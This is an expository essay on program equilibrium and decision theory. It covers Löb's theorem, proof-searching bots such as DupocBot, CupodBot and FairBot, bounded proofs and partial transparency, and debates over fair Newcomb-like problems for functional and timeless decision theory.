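Löb's theorem is the main step in showing that both programs cooperate, and its proof avoids the regress with a finite argument that refers to itself once. Critch and colleagues explain the proof with a sentence Ψ that refers to itself, much as a quine does: "If this sentence has a proof, both programs cooperate." Suppose Ψ has a proof. *S* can verify that proof and combine it with what Ψ states to prove that both programs cooperate. The programs find this proof and cooperate. So if Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate. That is what Ψ states, so this reasoning proves Ψ, and both programs do cooperate.

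For DupocBot, the proof also has to fit within *k* characters. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* gives a version of Löb's theorem for this case. Its conclusion holds for every *k* above some threshold, because the lengths of the proofs in the argument grow much more slowly than *k*.

Löb's theorem can also lead to mutual defection. *CupodBot*, for "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection", is DupocBot with C and D exchanged, so it cooperates unless it proves that its opponent will defect. For large *k*, two copies of CupodBot defect against each other, by the same argument with "both defect" in place of "both cooperate". They get 1 each, while two copies of DupocBot get 2 each, even though CupodBot cooperates by default and DupocBot defects by default.

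### Soundness, and changes of wording

A formal system is *sound* if everything it proves is true. DupocBot cooperates only after finding a proof that its opponent cooperates, so if its system is sound, it never cooperates with a defector and never gets 0. Its opponent therefore gets 2 if DupocBot cooperates and at most 1 if it defects. Two copies of DupocBot with a large *k* are in program equilibrium, since each gets 2 and neither designer can do better with another program.

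CliqueBot offers the same protection, but it defects against a copy of itself with one extra space. An extra space does not harm DupocBot. It changes the claim that the opponent has to prove, but the four steps above use only what the programs do with a proof, not how they are written. The programs can even be in different languages or use different formal systems. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* gives an example in which one FairBot's axioms say that Peano Arithmetic is consistent and the other's say that it is inconsistent. The two still cooperate, because each system can prove everything the argument needs. (The second system is not sound, so a FairBot that uses it loses the guarantee against exploitation.)

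Oesterheld shows that the designers need not even have had the same idea. He compares four programs:

- DupocBot, which he analyses without the limit on proof length.
- CIMCIC, which cooperates if it proves that its own cooperation implies its opponent's.
- PrudentBot, which cooperates if it proves that its opponent cooperates with it and defects against an unconditional defector.
- The ε-grounded program, which usually runs its opponent and copies the result.

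With suitable settings, any two of these cooperate, and each pair is a program equilibrium. CliqueBot cooperates with none of them. The proof for DupocBot and the ε-grounded program is short. If DupocBot can prove that the ε-grounded program cooperates, DupocBot cooperates, and the ε-grounded program copies it. So "the ε-grounded program cooperates" is true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem it is provable.

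### The rewritings

Now let an agent with text *s* play DupocBot, and let *k* be large enough for all the proofs involved.

| | DupocBot reads a text that provably cooperates with it | DupocBot reads a text that defects against it |
|---|---|---|
| Call site returns C | 2 | 0 |
| Call site returns D | 3 | 1 |

Output-only rewriting holds the opponent's move fixed. If *s* provably cooperates, changing the call site to return D doesn't affect the proof, because the proof is about the text of *s*, which hasn't changed. DupocBot still cooperates, so defecting looks better, with a payoff of 3 instead of 2. If *s* defects, DupocBot defects too, and defecting again looks better, with a payoff of 1 instead of 0.

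Rewriting both with constant programs gives 2 for C and 1 for D. A patched copy of a cooperating *s* also gets 1 if the patch makes it defect against DupocBot and changes nothing else. The statement DupocBot tries to prove is about the match it is playing, unlike the test in the 2013 contest's sample entry, so a patch for this one opponent is enough to make the statement false.

The payoff of 3 would require DupocBot to have a valid proof that *s* cooperates even though *s* defects. Because the proof system is sound, this cannot happen for any text anyone could submit.

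We could avoid such impossible combinations with the predictor in Newcomb's problem, without changing the text, by treating its run of *s* as another call site. This does not work for a proof searcher, which tries one string after another until one passes the check and never has to run *s*. A proof may trace the execution of *s* step by step, but it may also be a general argument, like the one from Löb's theorem, with no step where *s* returns a value that we could overwrite. To make DupocBot's conclusion follow the changed output, we would have to change which strings count as proofs. That alters logic as well as the world program, and we would also have to specify which other theorems change.

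PrudentBot makes the choice of replacement text matter again. Its designers wanted a program that would not waste cooperation on unconditional cooperators, which FairBot does. Suppose the agent is a FairBot and its opponent is PrudentBot, both without limits on proof length:

| Text that plays PrudentBot | Its action towards PrudentBot | Its action towards an unconditional defector | PrudentBot's move | Payoff |
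|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | C | D | C | 2 |
| FairBot, patched to defect against PrudentBot | D | D | D | 1 |
| Constant cooperator | C | C | D | 0 |
| Constant defector | D | D | D | 1 |

Replacing FairBot with constant programs gives 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. This breaks the actual-world condition, because FairBot does cooperate and gets 2. Keeping FairBot for the actual action and patching it for the other gives 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. With the contest's sample entry, the two kinds of replacement favoured the opposite actions, so neither kind favours one action in general.

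### When the proof is too long

So far DupocBot has behaved much like a predictor that runs the text, but the limit *k* on proof length changes this. Critch and colleagues illustrate the limit's effect with CupodBot playing against an unconditional defector. If *k* is 10, the proof that the defector defects does not fit into ten characters, so CupodBot cooperates by default and gets 0. If *k* is a billion, CupodBot finds the proof, defects and gets 1.

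The same limit can make DupocBot treat two programs differently even though they behave alike. The crudest way to cause this is to pad the opponent's text. The claim DupocBot tries to prove quotes that text, and in the formal system of Duclaux and colleagues a proof is at least as long as the statement it proves. If the formula has to spell out the whole text, adding a comment of more than *k* characters to a constant cooperator makes DupocBot defect, because no proof about the program can fit within the limit.

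*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* remedies padding by letting its programs search for longer proofs when the opponent's text is longer. They may search for proofs of up to *k* + G(*L*) characters, where *L* is the length of the opponent's text and G is an increasing function.

But a text can also be short and hard to prove things about. Consider this program, in which *n* stands for some large number written out in digits:

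```
def agent(me, other):
    return "D" if provable("0 == 1", n) else "C"
```

One such opponent searches for a proof of 0 = 1 of up to *n* characters, defects if it finds one, and cooperates otherwise. If the formal system is consistent, there is no such proof, so the program always cooperates, just like a constant cooperator. But to prove that it cooperates, DupocBot has to prove that the system contains no contradiction of up to *n* characters. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016) reviews what logicians know about the length of such proofs. The system can prove the statement for each *n*, since there are only finitely many strings to check. Harvey Friedman showed in 1979 that the length of the shortest proof grows at least as fast as *n*^ε, for some fixed ε > 0. Later work showed that it grows no faster than some polynomial in *n*.

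So for any *k* there is an *n* that makes the proof too long for DupocBot to find. The extra allowance G(*L*) helps little, because each digit added to *n* lengthens the text by only one character but multiplies Friedman's lower bound by 10^ε. For large enough *n*, the proof will therefore exceed any allowance that grows more slowly than exponentially with the length of the text.

| Agent's text | Agent's action | DupocBot's move | Agent's payoff |
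|---|---|---|---|
| Constant cooperator | C | C | 2 |
| Contradiction search, *n* small compared with *k* | C | C | 2 |
| Contradiction search, *n* very large | C | D | 0 |
| Constant defector | D | D | 1 |

Suppose *s* is the program in the third row. If the replacements are constant programs, the agent expects 2 from cooperating but actually gets 0. If the rule keeps *s* for the actual action, it assigns 0 to cooperating and 1 to defecting, the same as under output-only rewriting. This agent would have done better by defecting. Its designer would have done better still by submitting a cooperator that is easier to understand. Text-only rewriting measures the benefit of being easier to understand. The agent would have got 2 more if DupocBot had received the text of the constant cooperator instead of *s*.

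Critch and colleagues consider this a good feature. DupocBot rewards *legible* cooperation, meaning cooperation that others can verify with limited effort, but not "spaghetti code" that it cannot analyse, so designers have a reason to write clear programs. The payoff therefore depends on how a program is written as well as on what it does.

This can happen without anyone being deliberately obscure. Duclaux and colleagues study *CupodTrollBot*, which defects if it proves that its opponent's text is exactly CupodBot's, and otherwise cooperates. Against DupocBot, that statement is false, so CupodTrollBot finds no proof and cooperates. But to prove that CupodTrollBot cooperates, DupocBot has to show, in at most *k* characters, that a search through all proofs of up to *k* characters fails.

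Such certificates of failure do not always fit within the limit. Imagine a program that searches up to the limit for a proof that it defects, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. If the proof system is sound, the search must fail, because finding a proof would make the program cooperate and the proved statement false. The program therefore defects, but no proof of this fits within the limit.

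Whether DupocBot can prove that CupodTrollBot cooperates is an open problem. If it can, both players get 2; otherwise DupocBot gets 3 and CupodTrollBot gets 0. Duclaux and colleagues show that a short enough proof of cooperation would also yield an unexpectedly short proof that the system has no short contradictions, and nobody knows whether that second proof exists. A version of CupodTrollBot that compared the two texts directly would make the same decisions but be easy to prove things about, and for large *k* DupocBot would certainly cooperate with it.

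PrudentBot faces the same obstacle once it has a limit, because it must prove that its opponent defects against an unconditional defector. If the opponent also searches for proofs, PrudentBot must prove that the opponent's search fails. The unlimited PrudentBot does this in a stronger formal system, which adds the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. Duclaux and colleagues give a bounded version that uses the same system and the same limit for both checks. Two copies of it cooperate if the short proofs exist and otherwise defect.

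### What unlimited proofs guarantee

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* places no limit on proof length and defines a *modal agent* as one whose action depends only on which statements are provable about how its opponent acts towards it and towards certain simpler agents. FairBot, PrudentBot and the two constant programs are modal agents. The paper proves that if it is provable in Peano Arithmetic that two opponents act alike towards everyone, every modal agent treats them alike. CliqueBot is therefore not a modal agent, because it distinguishes programs that differ only by a space.

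The guarantee covers the contradiction search above. For any particular *n*, Peano Arithmetic can prove that the program always cooperates, so FairBot treats it like a constant cooperator. But the guarantee applies only when Peano Arithmetic can prove that the two opponents behave alike. Consider an agent defined by the formula "Peano Arithmetic is consistent", which cooperates with everyone if the formula is true and defects if it is false. The formula is true, so the agent always cooperates, but by Gödel's theorem Peano Arithmetic cannot prove this. FairBot therefore defects against it, which shows that even an unlimited proof searcher does not respond purely to behaviour.

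The guarantee also covers only how modal agents treat others, and other programs may still treat two equivalent agents differently. The paper's example is JustBot, which cooperates if it proves that its opponent cooperates with FairBot. JustBot and FairBot make the same decision about every opponent. But an opponent that compares texts can cooperate only with FairBot's exact text and defect against everything else. JustBot then cooperates with it and gets 0, while FairBot gets 2. FairBot is safe because it proves how the opponent responds to its own text, while JustBot proves only how the opponent responds to FairBot's.

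### DupocBot against CupodBot

The outcome of DupocBot against CupodBot was an open problem until Duclaux and colleagues solved it in November 2026. Critch and colleagues had conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, but they pointed out a gap in the symmetry argument for this outcome. The argument is that the programs are mirror images, so they should take opposite actions, and soundness rules out the case in which DupocBot cooperates and CupodBot defects. However, exchanging C and D in the programs does not exchange them inside the proof checker, so one program's search might succeed while the other's fails.

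Duclaux and colleagues close the gap by choosing a formal system that is itself symmetric. They add two symbols to Peano Arithmetic, one for each action, and an axiom that says one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1 without saying which. If someone exchanges the two symbols everywhere in a valid proof, the result is another valid proof of the same length. The argument then runs as follows:

1. DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates with it. CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot defects against it.
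2. Exchanging the actions turns one of these claims into the other, so either both searches succeed or both fail.
3. If both succeed, DupocBot cooperates and CupodBot defects. Soundness rules this out.
4. So both searches fail, and each program takes its default action. DupocBot defects and gets 3, while CupodBot cooperates and gets 0.

This holds for every *k*. Step 2 depends on how a program's text enters the formula. If the formula referred to DupocBot by an ordinary code number, swapping the action symbols would leave that number unchanged, and the formula would still be about DupocBot instead of CupodBot. Duclaux and colleagues therefore build each program's name out of the action symbols, so that swapping the symbols turns one program's name into the other's. Their theorem is about this system and may not hold for one that quotes the programs differently.

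They also wrote their framework in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Language-model agents wrote most of the formalisation's roughly 159,000 lines, and the work took about two months. To trust the results, a reader has to check only ten definitions. About 96,000 of the lines prove that the formal system can verify its own proofs with limited resources. The bounded version of Löb's theorem needs this fact, and Critch and colleagues had assumed a stronger form of it. Twelve programs make 78 possible pairings, counting each program against itself. The formalisation settles 69 of these and shows exactly how the other nine depend on the open question about short proofs.

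The work also corrects an example from Critch and colleagues. Their program DIMCID defects if it proves that its own cooperation implies its opponent's defection. For large *k* it defects against everyone, although they had stated that it cooperates with an unconditional cooperator. If DIMCID proves the implication, it defects, so "if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects" is true because DIMCID does not cooperate. The implication is therefore true if it has a proof, and by Löb's theorem it has one.

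### Readers that see only part of the text

Duclaux and colleagues then drop the assumption that each program sees the other's full text. In their model of *partial transparency*, a program receives a belief about its opponent, which assigns a probability to each program on a fixed list. A rule called a *transparency map* determines which belief each submitted program produces in its opponent. At one extreme, the belief identifies the program exactly, as in the games above. At the other, the belief is the same for all programs, so submitting a program amounts to choosing an action in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma.

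DupocBot's counterpart in this model considers every program its opponent might be. For each candidate, it searches for a proof that the candidate would cooperate if told which program it was facing. It then adds up the probabilities of the candidates for which it found a proof, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold α, which measures its caution. For example, if α is 0.6 and its belief assigns 0.7 to a copy of itself and 0.3 to an unconditional defector, it cooperates. If the opponent is actually the defector, DupocBot's counterpart gets 0. Its proofs are correct, but they are about a text that its opponent did not submit, so soundness no longer protects it.

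Duclaux and colleagues also prove that partial information is useless if both players have what they call *undetectable deviations*. A player has these if, for any program it has submitted, any belief it receives and any action it might want to take, some other program would take that action while producing the same belief in the opponent. The only outcomes of equilibria without randomisation are then those of the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. In one of their examples, the opponent observes only how a program behaves on certain test inputs, so a designer can change what the program does on any other input without detection.

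In such a case, the choice between the rewritings makes no difference. If *t* defects and produces the same belief as *s*, the opponent's move is the same for both, so W(D, *t*) equals W(D, *s*). Defecting then gains 1 under either output-only rewriting or rewriting both with *t*. A hash check on the upgradeable proxy's code was an example.

To see how much information cooperation requires, Duclaux and colleagues ran experiments with eight programs, among them DupocBot, CupodBot and the two constant programs. The payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1 again made the game a Prisoner's Dilemma. They measured transparency, from 0 to 1, as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the belief removes. In one set of experiments the beliefs reflected behaviour, so a program was easy to confuse with others that acted the same way towards most opponents. In the other set they reflected text,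 so a program was easy to confuse with others whose code differed by few edits. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

| Caution α | Beliefs based on behaviour | Beliefs based on text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

More cautious programs need more information to cooperate, and those that insist on certainty need complete information. Cooperation starts at a lower level of information with beliefs about text when caution is 0.7 or less, and with beliefs about behaviour when it is 0.8 or 0.9. Mutual defection remained an equilibrium at every level. But when the researchers simulated populations in which successful programs spread, every population at or above the threshold ended in full cooperation. Below it, populations ended in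 mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they kept cycling.

These thresholds assume that the short proofs in the open cases do not exist. If they exist, full cooperation still occurs at high transparency, but there is no longer a single threshold. At the higher levels of caution, full cooperation also occurs in some ranges of low transparency, then disappears and returns as transparency rises.

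## Worlds that pay for the text itself

The readers so far mostly examine an agent's text to find out how the agent will act. A world program can also pay for features of the text that don't affect the action. Arbital's *Fair problem class*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, gives an example. An agent receives $10 if it chooses X over Y because X comes first in the alphabet. If it chooses X for any other reason, such as wanting the money, it gets nothing. As a world program:

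```
def world():
    text = source(agent)
    choice = agent()
    return 10 if choice == "X" and alphabetizes(text) else 0
```

The reader `alphabetizes` checks whether the text picks its option by alphabetical order. Here are two agents it might receive:

```
def agent(): return min("X", "Y")
def agent(): return max("X", "Y", key={"X": 10, "Y": 0}.get)
```

The first program returns whichever letter comes earlier in the alphabet. The second looks up a prize for each letter and returns the letter with the larger prize. Both return X, but the first gets $10 and the second gets nothing.

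The second agent can't change this, and output-only rewriting gives it 0 for both X and Y. Its designer could have earned $10 by submitting the first text. For the first agent, output-only rewriting gives 10 for X and 0 for Y, which is correct for the actual choice. Substituting a constant program works less well. The text `return "X"` doesn't alphabetize anything, so a rule that substitutes it assigns 0 to choosing X, even though the first agent chooses X and gets 10.

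### Fair and decision-determined problems

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar case, in which a predictor rewards exactly the agents that follow the alphabetical rule. They raise it because causal decision theorists complain that Newcomb's problem likewise rewards an irrational way of choosing. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that Newcomb's predictor responds to a prediction of the decision and ignores how the agent reaches it, so anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million.

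Informally, a problem is *fair* if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does in the dilemma at hand. Yudkowsky earlier called such problems *decision-determined*. The payoff may depend on the choice the agent makes in a decision it really faces, even if it is computed before the agent chooses, but on nothing else about the agent. In an *action-determined* problem, the payoff may depend only on actions the agent has already taken when it is computed. Causal decision theory does as well as any theory on action-determined problems. Newcomb's problem is decision-determined but not action-determined.

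Whether a world is fair depends on how it determines payoffs, not on its past results. Suppose a world pays 10 for X unless the agent's text contains the word "zebra", and nobody has yet submitted such a text. Everyone who chose X has received 10, but the world is still unfair because its payoffs depend on the text as well as the choice.

Robert Nozick's original statement of Newcomb's problem fails Yudkowsky's test. In it, the predictor leaves box B empty if it expects the agent to decide by tossing a coin. An agent who takes one box because a coin landed heads then gets nothing, while one who takes it after reflection gets a million. If we count the probabilities of an agent's actions as part of its behaviour, a behaviour-only reader could still tell these agents apart by running the text many times and counting the results.

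Without some restriction of this kind, no text can be best in every world. For any text *s*, consider a world that gives the agent 0 if its text is *s* and 10 otherwise, whatever the agent does. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the same is true of decision theories, since someone can always punish the followers of a particular theory.

### A proposition about behaviour-only readers

Fairness is relevant to the choice of replacement text. The following two-part proposition is derived here from the definitions of W and of a behaviour-only reader.

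1. Suppose every reader in a world program is behaviour-only. If *t* and *t′* behave alike on all inputs and both output *a*, then W(a, t) = W(a, t′). Rewriting both therefore gives the actual action its actual payoff, provided that the replacement text for that action behaves like *s* on all inputs.
2. Suppose some reader returns different results for two texts *t* and *t′* that behave alike on all inputs and output *a*. Then one can choose payoffs for which *a* looks better than another action *b* if the replacement text is *t*, and worse if it is *t′*.

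The first part follows from comparing two runs of the world program, one with *t* and one with *t′*. The agent affects a run only through what the call sites and readers return. The call sites return *a* in both runs, so the runs are the same up to the first reader. That reader gives the same result in both, so they remain the same up to the next reader, and so on until the payoff. For the claim about the actual action, let *t′* be *s*. Then W(a, t) = W(a, s), which is what the agent actually gets. The imagined world contains a different text from the actual one, but the actual-world condition holds for payoffs.

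For the second part, let the world's payoff depend only on the action and on the result of the reader that distinguishes the texts:

| | Reader returns its result for *t* | Reader returns anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Call site returns *a* | 2 | 0 |
| Call site returns *b* | 1 | 1 |

Action *a* is worth 2 if the replacement is *t* and 0 if it is *t′*. Action *b* is worth 1 under any replacement, so which action looks better depends on whether the rule substitutes *t* or *t′*. If the agent's actual text is *t′*, a rule that substitutes *t* also violates the actual-world condition, because the agent expects 2 from *a* and gets 0.

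The second part is only a claim that such payoffs exist. If a world computes a hash of the agent's text but never uses the hash, the wording makes no difference.

The proviso in the first part also matters, because the sample entry from the 2013 contest, though behaviour-only, responds to how an agent treats an unconditional cooperator. A constant program can therefore get a different payoff from the one *s* gets. The proposition removes the problem of wording but does not settle whether the counterfactual should change the agent's behaviour on one input or on all of them.

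That case also separates two meanings of "fair". Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem unfair if it punishes an agent for what it would do in a different problem, and the sample entry does this. On Arbital, a problem is fair if payoffs depend only on an agent's choices and policies, where a policy specifies what the agent does on every input. The sample entry is fair by this definition. A version of the alphabetical problem is also fair in this sense if the agent receives a list of options as input and the world tests it on other lists. The alphabetizer reveals its rule through its behaviour if it picks a worthless option called A over a valuable one called B.

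### Agent Simulates Predictor

Few practical readers satisfy the proposition's condition exactly. *Rice's theorem*, a basic result in computability theory, implies that a reader for a general-purpose language must return the same result for every text if it always finishes and responds only to behaviour. A predictor that runs the text is exempt only because it runs forever if the text does. Any predictor with a time limit must therefore either return the same result for every text or treat some equivalent programs differently.

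Gary Drescher's *Agent Simulates Predictor* is Newcomb's problem with an agent that has much more computing power than the predictor. The agent can run the predictor and learn what is in box B before choosing. Taking both boxes then looks better by $1,000 whether box B is full or empty. The predictor cannot run the agent, but it can work out by general reasoning that such an agent will take both boxes, so it leaves box B empty. The agent gets $1,000, nearly $1 million less than it would have gotten without the extra computing power.

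*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives a formal model in which the agent and the predictor both search for proofs. The predictor looks for a proof of what the agent will do, and fills box B only if it proves that the agent takes one box. The agent looks for a proof that one of its actions yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and takes the first action for which it finds such a proof. One of the two uses Peano Arithmetic with no limit on proof length, and the other uses ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, with a limit *N*. ZFC is the stronger system and can prove that Peano Arithmetic is sound.

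| Predictor's system | Agent's system | Agent takes | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peano Arithmetic, no limit | ZFC, limit *N* | One box | 1,000,000 |
| ZFC, limit *N* | Peano Arithmetic, no limit | Both boxes | 1,000 |

In the first row, the agent's search is finite, so Peano Arithmetic can prove its result. ZFC can prove this, and also that everything Peano Arithmetic proves is true. ZFC therefore proves that the predictor fills the box exactly when the agent takes one box. The agent finds no proof that it can get $1,001,000, then finds a proof that taking one box yields $1,000,000, so it takes one box.

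In the second row, only the predictor's search is finite, and the agent's system can trace it. If box B is full, the agent proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000. If box B is empty, the agent proves that taking both yields $1,000 and finds no proof of anything better. The agent takes both boxes in either case. ZFC has a short proof of this, so the predictor leaves box B empty.

A commenter on the post noted that the second agent is arguably right to take both boxes, because its system cannot prove that the predictor's system is consistent. But the commenter found it worrying that the agent proves "if I take one box, I get $0" rather than "if I take one box, I get $1,000,000".

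By the proposition's test, a problem with such a weak predictor is unfair. The one-line program `return "one"` takes one box, and so does a program that runs the predictor, does a very long calculation, ignores the results and returns "one". If the predictor can't analyse the second program within its limit, it leaves box B empty for that program, so the first gets $1,000,000 and the second gets $0. DupocBot made the same distinction between a constant cooperator and a program that searched for contradictions.

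Still, unlike the alphabetical world, this predictor is meant to predict the agent's choice, and the wording of the source code matters only where the predictor's analysis fails. Nearly every real predictor has this weakness, so a definition that excludes the problem leaves a decision theory untested on a common kind of situation.

*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* takes up a bargaining example from Soares and Fallenstein. A human and a program each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each receives the number they wrote; otherwise, both receive nothing. The program can simulate the human perfectly and makes the best reply. A human who knows this writes 9, and the program then does best by writing 1. A program that always writes 5 would receive 5 when playing a human who understood it.

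The program in this example loses because of how it uses its power. It could simulate the human and then disregard the result, which would avoid the loss if its text made this clear enough for the human to rely on. Being powerful may sometimes be a disadvantage among other agents that no decision theory should be expected to remove, but that doesn't explain this loss.

Repeating the game gives another way to classify the problem. In a long series of these games, a predictor that can study what the agent did in earlier rounds can learn the agent's policy from that record, whatever the source code looks like, so in the long run only the policy affects the payoff. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* describes a theory for sequences of decisions whose notion of fairness can include Agent Simulates Predictor. The theory uses *logical inductors*, algorithms that gradually learn to assign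 reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements. When the writeup appeared in 2018, basic questions about the theory's performance were still open. Its notion of fairness also doesn't help an agent that plays only once.

### Rewarding endorsement

Now suppose the predictor fills box B only if the agent will take one box and also endorses doing so. Consider two programs:

```
def agent():
    value = {"one": 1_000_000, "two": 1_000}
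    return max(value, key=value.get)

def agent():
    value = {"one": 0, "two": 1_000}
    return min(value)
```

The first program takes the option it values more highly. The second values taking both boxes more highly but chooses by alphabetical order, so it also returns "one". If the predictor checks which option each program's table of values ranks higher, the first program gets $1,000,000 and the second gets $0. The problem is unfair on every definition above because the programs behave alike but receive different amounts.

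The verdict changes if the predictor asks the agent which choice it endorses, because answering is something the agent does. If the question is part of the dilemma, the answer is a second action, and even Yudkowsky and Soares's narrow definition allows payoffs to depend on it. If the predictor only works out what the agent would answer, without asking, the problem is fair under Arbital's definition but not under the narrow one. In both versions, an agent can give the rewarded answer while its internal table of values favours two boxes. If the payoff also depends on whether the answer is sincere, it depends on the text itself again.

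### Losing in a world that never reads the text

One might hope that some decision theory does best in every fair problem. *Problematic Problems for TDT* (2012) challenges this hope for *timeless decision theory* (TDT), a forerunner of functional decision theory. In its first problem, the predictor has simulated a TDT agent facing this same problem and has filled box B if the simulated agent took one box:

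```
def world():
    box_b = 1_000_000 if run(stored) == "one" else 0
    return box_b + (1_000 if agent() == "two" else 0)
```

Here `stored` is the text of a TDT agent. A TDT agent reasons that the simulation will decide as it does, so it takes one box and gets $1,000,000. An agent that follows another theory can work out that the simulation took one box, so it takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. No reader receives the actual agent's text, so the first part of the proposition applies trivially.

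The post's second problem has ten boxes. The predictor puts $1 million in the box that a simulated TDT agent is least likely to choose, breaking ties in favor of the lowest-numbered box. A TDT agent's best strategy is to pick at random, which gives it a 10% chance of getting the money. Any other agent can work this out and take the first box. Adding more boxes makes the TDT agent's chance arbitrarily small.

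Commenters replied that the first problem does discriminate, in a disguised way, because a TDT agent has to consider that it may be the simulation, while agents with other theories know they are not. One commenter imagined two TDT programs, Alice and Bob, that differ only in a code comment containing their names. If the predictor reveals that it simulated Alice, Bob notices the difference in the text and safely takes both boxes. But in another problem, the predictor simulates Bob. Programs that treat such small differences as important may also stop cooperating with each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma, as CliqueBot does.

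Another commenter removed the apparent discrimination by letting a coin decide whether the predictor simulates a TDT agent or a causal decision theorist. The TDT agent takes one box and averages $500,000, while the causal decision theorist takes both and averages $501,000. If the TDT agent also took both, each would get $1,000, so the causal decision theorist's higher average depends on the TDT agent taking only one.

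Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, generalises the difficulty. The agent may take either a transparent box containing $1,000 or an opaque box, but not both. The opaque box is empty if a given decision theory permits taking it, and contains $2,000 otherwise. If the theory recommends the transparent box, its followers get $1,000, while anyone who takes the opaque box gets $2,000. If it recommends the opaque box, its followers get nothing, while anyone who takes the transparent box gets $1,000. If it permits both, the opaque box is empty, and a rival theory that always takes the transparent box does at least as well and sometimes better. The setup requires only computing what the theory recommends, so nobody has to read or predict the agent.

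Skalse considers the reply that agents with different decision theories don't face the same problem. An agent that knows its own theory can infer its own action, so two such agents start from different beliefs about how their actions relate to what is in the box. But by that standard, causal and evidential decision theorists who know their own theories don't face the same Newcomb's problem either, yet comparing their winnings is a standard argument for taking one box.

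In this notation, the two agents differ in their call sites. If an agent's text is the one whose recommendation fills the box, calculating that recommendation is a second run of the agent. For any other agent, the calculation is a fixed fact about the world. With behaviour-only readers, rewording a text makes no difference to W(a, t), but W can still have different call sites for different agents.

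Some positive results still hold for fair problems. A problem is *provably extensional* if one can prove that agents who take the same action get the same outcome. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* considers an agent that searches for proofs of what its actions imply. On any provably extensional problem, this agent does at least as well as a given rival if its axioms are strong enough to prove which action the rival takes and what the rival gets. This is compatible with Skalse's argument because an agent with stronger axioms is a different agent, with its own counterexample.

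### Does fairness shield a theory from its failures?

Yudkowsky and Soares say they know of no intuitively fair dilemma in which functional decision theory loses to a rival, but they concede that they lack a formal definition of fairness. In one of their examples, someone keeps a copy of Fiona, their name for a follower of functional decision theory, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses, while agents with other theories may win. The game seems to meet their informal definition of fairness, because the payoff depends only on the action. They still call it unfair to Fiona, and would compare her result with that of Carl, a causal decision theorist, in a game that punishes people for acting like Carl. They don't know how to construct such a matching game in general.

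In the discussion of *Problematic Problems for TDT*, its author said the best suggestion so far was likewise to adjust the definition of a fair problem until these problems also counted as unfair. If we exclude problems because a theory loses on them, it is no achievement for the theory to win on all the rest.

Defenders have a better case when the punishment plainly targets the theory. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* imagines a government that tortures everyone who believes in functional decision theory. A commenter replied that one can write the same law against any theory, so we learn nothing about this one from the example. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* also appeals to symmetry, arguing that critics hold decision theories to a standard they wouldn't apply to any other method of making decisions. The symmetry is exact if we consider only which laws are possible,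 but a law actually in force would be a good reason not to adopt the theory it punishes. That reason bears on which theory a designer should give an agent, but it doesn't help an agent that already has a theory decide between two boxes.

Unfair problems can still test the agent's choice. A commenter on the 2012 post described a version of Newcomb's problem in which causal decision theorists receive an extra billion dollars just for showing up. A TDT agent cannot get the billion, but it should still leave with $1,000,000 rather than $1,000. The sensible comparison is with what the same agent could have got, not with what the richest agent got. A commenter under *Identity and quining in UDT* makes a similar point about problems like Skalse's, arguing that since every algorithm loses somewhere, the standard for a good one must be more lenient than never losing.

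Some strong objections remain even when the theory is restricted to fair problems. In William MacAskill's Bomb case, from *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the agent knows that the left box contains a bomb and that the right box costs $100. The predictor put the bomb there because it predicted that the agent would take the right box, so the prediction is wrong if the agent takes the left one. Functional decision theory recommends the left box because an agent that takes it will almost always find no bomb there and save $100. MacAskill finds it implausible that an agent should knowingly choose a painful death. The case is fair because the payoff depends only on the choice and a prediction of it. The dispute is about whether the prediction should change with the choice, and the wording of the agent's source code is irrelevant to it.

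### Why the comparer is unfair but useful

CliqueBot, the program in Tennenholtz's equilibrium, fails the test of fairness. Another program could store CliqueBot's text as data and cooperate only with opponents whose text matches it. This program would respond to every opponent exactly as CliqueBot does. But CliqueBot cooperates with a copy of itself and defects against this program, so the copy gets 2 and this program gets 0 for the same behaviour.

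The equilibrium is still useful for answering the designer's question, which needs no replacement texts. The sensitivity to wording even helps, because it makes deviating unprofitable.

CliqueBot's reward for one particular text also has a purpose, since a program with matching text will cooperate in return. The $10 in the alphabetical world has no such purpose, because the choice of X is already visible at the call site and the right kind of text gives no further assurance about what the agent will do.

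## An agent that leaves its text alone and proves what each action implies

Output-only rewriting and rewriting both fix in advance which parts of the world respond when the agent considers another action. An agent can avoid that choice by editing nothing. It assumes that its own text returns a certain action, derives the payoff that follows, and lets logic determine how each reader responds. The agent in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* works roughly like this:

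```
def agent():
    best, choice = None, actions[0]
    for a in actions:
        for u in payoffs:
            claim = ("agent() == " + quote(a) +
                     " implies world() == " + quote(u))
            if provable(claim, n) and (best is None or u > best):
                best, choice = u, a
    return choice
```

As before, `provable` searches all proofs of up to `n` characters, and "implies" has its ordinary logical meaning, so a false premise implies everything. The agent returns the action with the highest payoff it can prove. If it finds no proof, this version returns the first action on its list. Slepnev suggested returning a random action or zero instead.

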